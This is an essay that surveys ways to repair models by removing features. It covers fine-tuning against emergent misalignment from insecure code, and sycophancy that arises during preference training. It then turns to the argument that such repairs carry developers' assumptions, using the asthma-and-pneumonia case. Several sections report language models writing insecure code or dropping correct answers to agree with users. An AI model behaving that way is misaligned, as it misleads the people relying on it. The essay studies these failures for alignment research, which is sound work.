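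In all three tasks, the researchers chose which directions to remove. They needed to know what behavior they wanted, but they didn't need examples of the failure. This is clearest for the paired questions. If the training answers fit both a sports question and a sentiment question, ablating sports should produce a model that answers the sentiment question, and ablating sentiment should produce one that answers the sports question. Both models would be consistent with every training label. For insecure code, "misaligned" is a much broader description than "sports" or "sentiment". A latent that responds to violence may respond to crime novels as well as to threats, so someone fine-tuning a model to write thrillers would have reason to keep it.

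Automated descriptions of the directions save time, but kh4dien and colleagues found them less reliable than human ones. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) avoids choosing concepts in advance, but someone still has to recognise a fine-tuned version of the model as misaligned. It compares that version with the original model to find latents that help cause the misalignment, then penalises fine-tuning only when it strengthens those latents in the harmful direction.

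A commenter on the post by kh4dien and colleagues notes that adding the unwanted direction during training can also work. If the researcher supplies the shift towards malice, training is less likely to produce it, and the shift disappears when the researcher stops adding it.

Simpler remedies include stopping training early and mixing in safety examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, in seven training runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, although the figure was only 75% in one run. Stopping early would have avoided most of the misalignment with little loss in learning the task. kh4dien and colleagues report less favourable results for shorter training, but they used different models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared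 several defences and found that mixing in selected safety examples worked best overall. kh4dien and colleagues also expect examples of good behaviour to work better than CAFT where such examples are available. Early stopping also requires a test that reveals the misalignment, so the case for CAFT is strongest where no such test exists. The experiments by kh4dien and colleagues don't cover that case, because they chose tasks that are easy to evaluate.

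### Ablation at run time and during training

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares ablation in a finished model with ablation during training, using insecure code that comes with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". A small language model wrote insecure code 16.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 76.7% of the time after fine-tuning on this code. The warnings barely helped, since the rate was 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without them.

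Enkhbayar then picked four SAE latents that were unusually active during insecure output. Setting them to zero at run time left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning with the latents held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with what Enkhbayar calls a modest loss of general coding ability.

Enkhbayar suggests that run-time ablation fails because other circuits compensate, but this doesn't fully explain the contrast. If they do compensate, the model can write insecure code without the four latents, and further training on insecure code should strengthen those other circuits. The models in kh4dien and colleagues' experiment did keep writing insecure code. Enkhbayar's second round of fine-tuning may have used different data, which could have caused the drop by itself, but Enkhbayar doesn't describe the data or report a control run without the ablation.

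The study has other weaknesses. It has a single author and uses models of at most 3 billion parameters. The behavioural tests used Llama, but the latents came from an autoencoder for Gemma. The text describes ablating four latents, but the matching figure's caption names a fifth. Enkhbayar gives no sample sizes, though the main percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If the 0% also came from 30 outputs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The 88% can't come from 30 outputs, so at least that test used a different number. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ablation during training succeeds where run-time ablation fails, though it is a reason to run a larger experiment.

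### Sycophancy from harmless-looking data

In both experiments on insecure code, the training data visibly contained something bad. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that an unwanted behaviour, sycophantic agreement, can come from data in which almost no example shows it. To measure this behaviour, they ask a model a multiple-choice question and, when it answers correctly, object ("Are you sure?", "That's wrong! Try again."). The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of these conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

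For OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented language model, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and increases the margin

$$m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y^+)$ and $\pi_\theta(y^-)$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives their probabilities before DPO, and $\beta$ scales the margin. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the probability of the chosen reply and halving that of the rejected one gives a margin of about 1.39.

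In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the chosen reply and a small one the rejected reply. In tests, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training with the chosen and rejected replies swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. But only 11 examples in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed sycophantic agreement. Removing the 60,000 examples most closely aligned with the change in behaviour didn't reduce it. The model had apparently learned from a slight difference spread over many pairs, so there was no small set of bad examples to delete.

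Fel and colleagues used this setting to test their reliance penalty on language models. The margin replaces the class score, so the penalty discourages the model from preferring a reply because of its position along a sycophancy direction. Unlike CAFT, the method ablates nothing. With the Gradient × Input penalty, sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level, while the average score on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

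Data filtering, changes to the reward and special training prompts did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by reducing what the model learns. Adding the sycophancy direction during training helped moderately. Other versions of the reliance penalty failed, including Shuffle, which had been among the best on bird pictures, so the earlier experiments wouldn't have predicted which version would work. The concept remained readable after training. The original direction's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe detected the concept perfectly.

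### Which agreement is unwanted

Users are sometimes right, so most developers don't want a model that never gives in. Blank and colleagues use an answer key and count a switch as sycophantic only if the model goes from a right answer to a wrong one. The preference data also appeared to favour agreement with true premises over agreement with false ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that reply was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

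The direction that Fel and colleagues penalise isolates the unwanted concept less precisely. They built one version from scripted replies to the same challenged question, contrasting "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" with "I disagree". Steering along it could change how often the model gave in, from 0% to 90% of the time, so it clearly affects the behaviour. But when a language model that hadn't been told the direction's purpose described the texts that activated it, most descriptions concerned formatting and sentence boundaries. The researchers named it "sycophancy" because of the contrast they wrote, whereas in CAFT researchers name a direction after reading what it responds to.

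For the run in which they tracked readability, they built a direction from 2,217 of the model's own replies that conceded and 2,489 that held firm. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, so every reply that conceded was also wrong. Conceding and being wrong are perfectly confounded in this sample, just as gender and profession were in the biographies. Let the first coordinate be 1 if a reply concedes and the second be 1 if its answer is wrong, with each 0 otherwise. The two groups lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the direction between them is about $(0.71, 0.71)$. A reply that rightly concedes lies at $(1, 0)$ and extends half as far along this direction as one that wrongly concedes, so a penalty on the direction could discourage both. Comparing wrong concessions with right ones would give the direction $(0, 1)$.

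The readability test has the same limitation. It uses only the words before the answer letter, such as the apology, and a model that rightly accepts a correction could use the same words. The evaluations of the repaired model measure wrong concessions and benchmark scores, but not how often it accepts a valid correction.

There is evidence that models represent agreement with true claims differently from agreement with false ones. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared the two on questions whose answers the model knew, such as 18 − 12. In the early layers of a Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Adding the direction for agreement with false claims at a layer where the two directions were distinct increased that agreement and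 left agreement with true claims nearly unchanged. A developer could in principle penalise only agreement with false claims, at least where the model knows the answer.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows what can go wrong with a steering direction built only from questions that the model first answered correctly. Steering Qwen3-4B away from giving in to objections reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to 0%, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. If about 66% of first answers are right, as in Lee's main test of this model, then before steering, abandoned answers lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and corrections raised it by 4.7. After steering, the model abandoned no right answers, but corrections raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the model changed its answers less often without becoming more accurate.

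This is a reason for caution about Fel and colleagues' method, but it doesn't refute it, because Lee steered a finished model, read its answer without letting it reason first, and used models of at most 8 billion parameters. When allowed to reason first, the same model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, and the two behaviours no longer seemed to share an internal signal.

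Other methods show a similar trade-off. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on data against sycophancy accepted only 27.4–46.7% of valid corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed a more credible source much less often (27% against 98%). These two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against sycophancy.

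Warranted agreement can be defined by an answer key or by whether the user's feedback contains useful evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) use the second standard in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They call giving in without such evidence "Unsupported-Yielding" and changing an answer because of it "Rational-Updating". A model that gives in can meet one standard and fail the other.

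| | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user gives good evidence** | Warranted by both standards | Unwanted by the answer key, warranted by the evidence |
| **The user gives no evidence** | Warranted by the answer key, unwanted by the evidence | Unwanted by both standards |

One objection Blank and colleagues use is "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." In their test, the first answer is always right, so a model that switches to a wrong answer counts as sycophantic. But a person who couldn't see the textbook might reasonably become less sure. Whether a training method should discourage that response depends on whether its developers want a model that ends up with the right answer or one that gives proper weight to what it hears. They would have to sort the example conversations differently to get a direction for each goal.

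## The argument that debugging imports developers' assumptions

To penalise sycophancy, a developer first has to sort example conversations into warranted and unwarranted agreement. Other repairs depend on similar decisions, which suggests a general argument against treating a successful repair as proof that the model is now right:

1. Training data often fit several sets of features equally well.
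2. The choice of what to remove therefore comes from outside the data.
3. In practice, it comes from developers, from annotators they instruct or from a model they prompt.
4. These judgements can be mistaken or contested.
5. The test set usually encodes the same judgement, so it can't expose the mistake.

According to this argument, a repair can pass every test and still entrench a developer's error. Bell and Wang defend much of this view, writing that when researchers state how a model should generalise, they implicitly decide which correlations are valid.

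### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that developers set aside for testing. This condition is stronger than the first premise, because ordinary testing can't distinguish between the models either.

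One of their examples comes from epidemics. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. The number of infected people then grows at first as

$$I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t}$$

so early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ it is 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ it is also 0.2. Both versions predict that infections grow by 22% a day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$ with $R = \beta D$, which is 30% in the first version and 4.5% in the second. More case counts from the early weeks wouldn't help much to choose between them. Finding out how long patients stay infectious would.

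D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The models' accuracies on ordinary test images were almost identical, at 75.9% ± 0.11. They report that models that perform equally well on such a test can still behave very differently in use.

This is good evidence that many models fit equally well, but it doesn't quite establish that they use different sets of features, because two of the 50 networks might use the same features to different degrees. Perfect confounding is a clearer case. If all the professors in a set of biographies are men and all the nurses are women, a classifier that uses gender fits the data as well as one that uses profession.

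Many spurious correlations have counterexamples in the training data. In the ordinary Waterbirds training set, the few birds on the unusual background are evidence against relying on the background, even if a network can memorise those birds instead. It is therefore fair for the first premise to use "often", though not "always".

### Who makes the choice

Fel and colleagues state the second premise almost as a definition. If two features lower the training loss equally, the training objective favors neither, so a developer who prefers one has to add a further requirement. They call this requirement a specification and write it as a constraint that selects among models with the same loss.

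The requirement has to come from outside the training set, but it can still be based on fact. Doctors can measure how long an infection lasts, for example, even if early case counts don't contain that information. Zech and colleagues learned a good deal about their pneumonia network by testing it at a third hospital. Even if nobody adds a requirement, training produces one particular model, which depends on the network's design and the random seed, neither of which is in the data.

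The third premise concerns who supplies the requirement, and the repairs in the literature fit it well. Marks and colleagues read the latents themselves. One researcher did most of the labelling for SpuFix. Karvonen and colleagues prompted a language model but wrote the standard themselves, as did Fel and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues left a language model to catch most of their spurious features.

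The standard for calling a feature spurious sometimes comes from outside the development team. A law may forbid using gender in hiring regardless of what the developers think, and doctors know things about treatment that machine-learning researchers would not guess. Even then, a developer usually has to translate the standard into a list of latents or a direction to remove.

### Asthma and pneumonia

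A well-known medical case shows how much the judgement of a feature can depend on the model's purpose. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model. A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

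Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, which worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in a lecture that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. Following a model that recommended treating them at home would have withdrawn the intensive care that made their risk look low.

The data contain information about

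$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$$

under the care that asthmatics usually receive, whereas the decision requires

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ \mathrm{do}(\text{treat at home}))$$

If hospitals hardly ever send asthmatics with pneumonia home, more records from the same hospitals won't supply the second number.

D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from underspecification. The hospital records support the asthma rule in both training and testing, and a person has to overrule them. The first premise is therefore narrower than it needs to be. It only needs to say that the data don't determine which features suit the purpose, either because they fit several equally well or because they fit the wrong one best.

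The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to fix this, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but used logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

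Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.843). It had also learned the asthma pattern, but this time as a single term that a person could delete or redraw.

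Deleting and redrawing have different effects. Each term adds to the log odds of death, which are about −2.2 for a patient with a risk of 10%. The weights below are invented, and the patient is average in every other way.

| Asthma term | Predicted risk | For forecasting deaths under usual care | For deciding whom to admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.4) | 7% | Accurate | Dangerously low |
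| Deleted (0) | 10% | Too high | Probably still too low |
| Redrawn (+0.4) | 14% | Much too high | In the right direction, but the size is a guess |

Removing a feature therefore involves an assumption. Deleting the asthma term amounts to claiming that asthma makes no difference, but Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Ablating a latent in a neural network also involves an assumption, because the inserted value implies something about the input.

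The third column is there because of a remark by Caruana (2022) in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, and for that purpose the asthma term is correct. Whether the asthma pattern is spurious therefore depends on what the model is used for.

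Human judgement prevented the harm in this case, so the case is not only a warning against it. The danger of a mistaken edit is clearer with two other terms, which lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but want further investigation before anyone edits those terms. A less careful developer might delete both because they look wrong. If chest pain brought in people with mild pneumonia who would have recovered at home anyway, deleting that term would make the model worse at predicting risk.

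### Patterns that people cannot see

Doctors could understand the asthma rule once they had seen it, but people can't make sense of some other predictive patterns. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an image network mistake a dog for a cat. Many researchers regarded such failures as errors until Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* in 2019.

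In their main experiment, they altered training images slightly until a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with ordinary pictures of dogs labelled "cat". But a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class in ordinary photographs.

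Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed invisible changes that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the classes. So at least some of these failures are simple errors. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that useful invisible patterns exist, not that such patterns explain every failure. The two findings are compatible, and neither settles whether a model should use the patterns that do predict the class.

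A person reviewing latents would struggle to judge whether a pattern is spurious if it generalises but people cannot recognise it. Its latent would have no recognisable description, so the reviewer could only keep it on trust or remove it for being unreadable. Removing it makes sense in a system that faces attackers, who can alter the pattern without anyone noticing. In microscope images that nobody has a motive to manipulate, removing it might discard a sign of disease that doctors miss. Whether the pattern counts as spurious again depends on whether the criterion is human likeness or generalisation.

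These two cases show that judgements about features can be contested and depend on what the model is used for. Neither is a confirmed mistake, in which developers removed a feature that later evidence showed to be legitimate. The fourth premise is only that such mistakes can happen, which is hard to deny, but it leaves open how often they do.

### What a test set can expose

Marks and colleagues tested their repair on biographies labelled by profession, so the test could only measure how well the repair removed gender, which they had decided to remove.

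The jigsaw pattern that Anders and colleagues classed as an artefact is a more debatable example. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, and 50 of them are photographs of pandas and other things with the puzzle pattern edited in but their original labels kept. Two networks label the other 950 correctly. The repaired network ignores the pattern and gives the 50 pictures their original labels, so it scores 100%. The other network calls them all jigsaw puzzles and scores 95%. If the people who will use the network would also call these pictures jigsaw puzzles, then by their standard the second network is always right and the repaired one is right 95% of the time, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order.

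D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing among equivalent models with stress tests designed for the application. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the developers' judgement. They say, in a passage quoted by Datanami (2020), that the conditions across which a medical model must generalise depend partly on "the goals of the practitioners".

Tests also influence which features anyone examines. According to Bell and Wang, researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only after it has caused failures on a test set. A feature that nobody suspects therefore tends to go unrepaired and to have no test group of its own.

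The fifth premise has exceptions. A pneumonia network that fails on X-rays from a third hospital fails there whatever its developers believe about metal tokens. In the asthma case, the test set contradicts the developers' judgement. Caruana notes in his slides that predicting patterns like this one gives a model high accuracy on the test set. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the score a little while making the model safer for admission decisions, so someone who trusted the test score alone would have kept the term.

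With these qualifications, it follows that a wrong judgement can go undetected, because no test will reveal the error if every test relies on that judgement. The argument includes no estimate of how often this happens, and "every test" can only mean the tests that someone has built. "Fix in place" also describes some repairs better than others. A developer can remove an extra projection layer from a frozen network in a minute, but can't easily undo a penalty applied throughout training unless they kept the old weights.

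### Intent as a standard

Marks and colleagues would dispute this objection. They write that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict the labels too weakly. On this view, "importing assumptions" is just specifying the task, which someone has to do because no dataset alone determines what a model is for. If a hospital wants a classifier that recognises nurses by their work, removing the pronoun latents serves that purpose, just as choosing the labels did.

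This objection is largely right. It also narrows the fourth premise, because developers can hardly be mistaken about what they intend. They can still be mistaken about whether a given latent serves that intention. For example, people may describe a latent by its topic and overlook the grammatical pattern it responds to.

In the asthma case, the developers intended to predict the probability of death, and the asthma rule helped the models do that. By that standard, there was nothing to repair. But the probability of death was the wrong thing to predict for the decision the developers had in mind, and they realised this only because they understood how hospitals treat asthmatics. A developer's intention is a legitimate standard for a model, but it can be a poor guide to whether the model is safe to use.

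Bell and Wang trace spuriousness to "the developer's or user's" intent or expectations, but developers and users may disagree. Applicants rejected by a screener and patients sent home by a hospital also have intentions, but they had no part in writing the specification.

### Edits that anyone can read

A defender of repairs can also point out that every model depends on assumptions, and that an explicit edit at least makes them visible. Bell and Wang describe how developers used to write code to extract what they thought was relevant from the raw data. This was slow and error-prone, but it forced them to state their assumptions. Networks that learn their own features have replaced that practice. A list of 55 ablated latents makes some assumptions explicit again, since a critic can read the list, dispute an entry and switch the latent back on. Critics can't do this with the many small decisions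 that went into collecting a dataset.

This seems to me the best reason to prefer an explicit repair to a quiet change in the training data.

It works only as far as people can understand the edit. In the pneumonia model they can, because the asthma term shows everything that asthma contributes by itself. But the same paper describes a second model, with 4,456 terms, that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues explain this model's predictions for three patients rather than trying to examine it as a whole.

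SAE latents are even harder to interpret, because their descriptions can be wrong and don't cover the error term. A penalty applied during training leaves no list of edits to read. The developer can publish the penalty's direction and strength, but the resulting changes are spread across the weights.

### Models that nobody repairs

Leaving a model alone also embeds assumptions. Bell and Wang cite Amazon's automated screening tool, which ranked women's résumés lower because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. No developer had to program that preference. A hospital that used the unrepaired pneumonia model for admissions would be assuming that asthmatics go on receiving intensive care, even though it would be using the model to decide whether they got it. Even picking a seed means choosing how the model behaves, because 50 equally accurate networks can behave differently.

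There is no good answer to this objection, but the argument doesn't depend on one. It is a reason to examine a repaired model as critically as any other, instead of assuming that a debugged model is correct. It is not a reason to prefer an unrepaired model.

Fewer people shape a repair than a dataset. Hospital data records the habits of many doctors, though these habits can still be harmful, since all the doctors may treat asthmatics alike. But when one person does most of the labelling, as in SpuFix, that person's blind spot could affect every class.

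### When new data can correct a judgement

Calling a feature spurious is often a factual claim, and new data can refute it. Zech and colleagues greatly strengthened their case about hospital origin by equalising the pneumonia rates and retraining. Comparing patients who received the same care might show whether the suspicion about chest pain is wrong. Scientists routinely work with fallible assumptions and correct them as evidence arrives, so it would be strange to hold model repair to a higher standard.

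This reply is strong for the factual part of a judgement. Evidence can show whether a correlation holds at another hospital and whether treatment explains it. But more evidence, such as more pictures, won't settle whether a picture of a panda with puzzle lines across it should count as a jigsaw puzzle.

Even factual mistakes can be hard to discover. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care solely to obtain unbiased data. If a hospital had followed the asthma rule, new records would eventually have shown that it was wrong, but only because patients had died. Removing a feature can also hide evidence that the removal was a mistake. Nobody sees the cases in which the feature would have given the right answer unless someone keeps the old model for comparison.

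### Making mistakes easier to find

The simplest remedy is to record the criterion for calling a feature spurious and who applied it, because a removal is hard to dispute when the criterion is unstated. A useful record for the pneumonia model might read: "Asthma term raised, for admission decisions only, because the low death rate reflects intensive care; judged by two lung specialists." The specialists could still be wrong, but a doctor who reads the record will know which claim to check, and an insurer will know not to use the repaired version.

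Lopez-Paz and colleagues go further in *Measuring and Signing Fairness as Performance Under Multiple Stakeholder Distributions* (2022). They propose that each party with an interest in a system assemble its own test examples, with a passing score fixed beforehand. In the pneumonia case, an insurer could supply records of past patients and their actual outcomes, and admitting doctors could supply cases in which they consider home treatment dangerous. The model with the learned asthma term would do well on the insurer's test and badly on the doctors' test, and redrawing the term would reverse these results.

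This remedy responds to the fifth premise more directly than the others do, because the tests no longer all depend on a single judgement. It exposes the conflict but provides no way to resolve it. The insurer and the doctors can each have their own model, but a website with a single toxicity filter has to either publish or hide a given comment, even when groups of users disagree. Someone also has to decide which parties get to set a test, and people without data or technical help may find it hard to assemble one. If all the parties hold the same false belief, their tests will reflect it.

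Another option is to have several people judge each feature separately. Their agreement is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each misclassify 10% of latents as relevant or irrelevant. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the latents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and are both wrong about only about 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every latent and are wrong about 10%. For the 67 latents in SHIFT, that means less than one undetected mistake in the first case and about seven in the second.

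High agreement about which features are spurious can be a bad sign if the judges have similar backgrounds. Two machine-learning researchers may both miss what a nurse would notice in a biography. Two copies of the same language model with the same prompt are an even weaker check. Disagreement is often more informative because it shows which features need a closer look or where the task needs a clearer description.

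Finally, developers can keep a record of what they remove. For an ablation in a frozen network, they can save the list of ablated latents and the values that replaced them. They can then run the original and repaired models side by side and store the cases where the outputs differ. If the models disagree on 2% of 10,000 inputs, a small panel that includes people who didn't design the repair can review all 200 cases.

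When the true outcomes become known later, the stored cases can also show which model was right more often. But these comparisons need to be interpreted as carefully as the original data. If the repaired pneumonia model recommends admitting a patient with asthma and the patient survives, the outcome appears to support the old model, which had predicted a low risk, unless the reviewer knows that the patient spent the week in intensive care.
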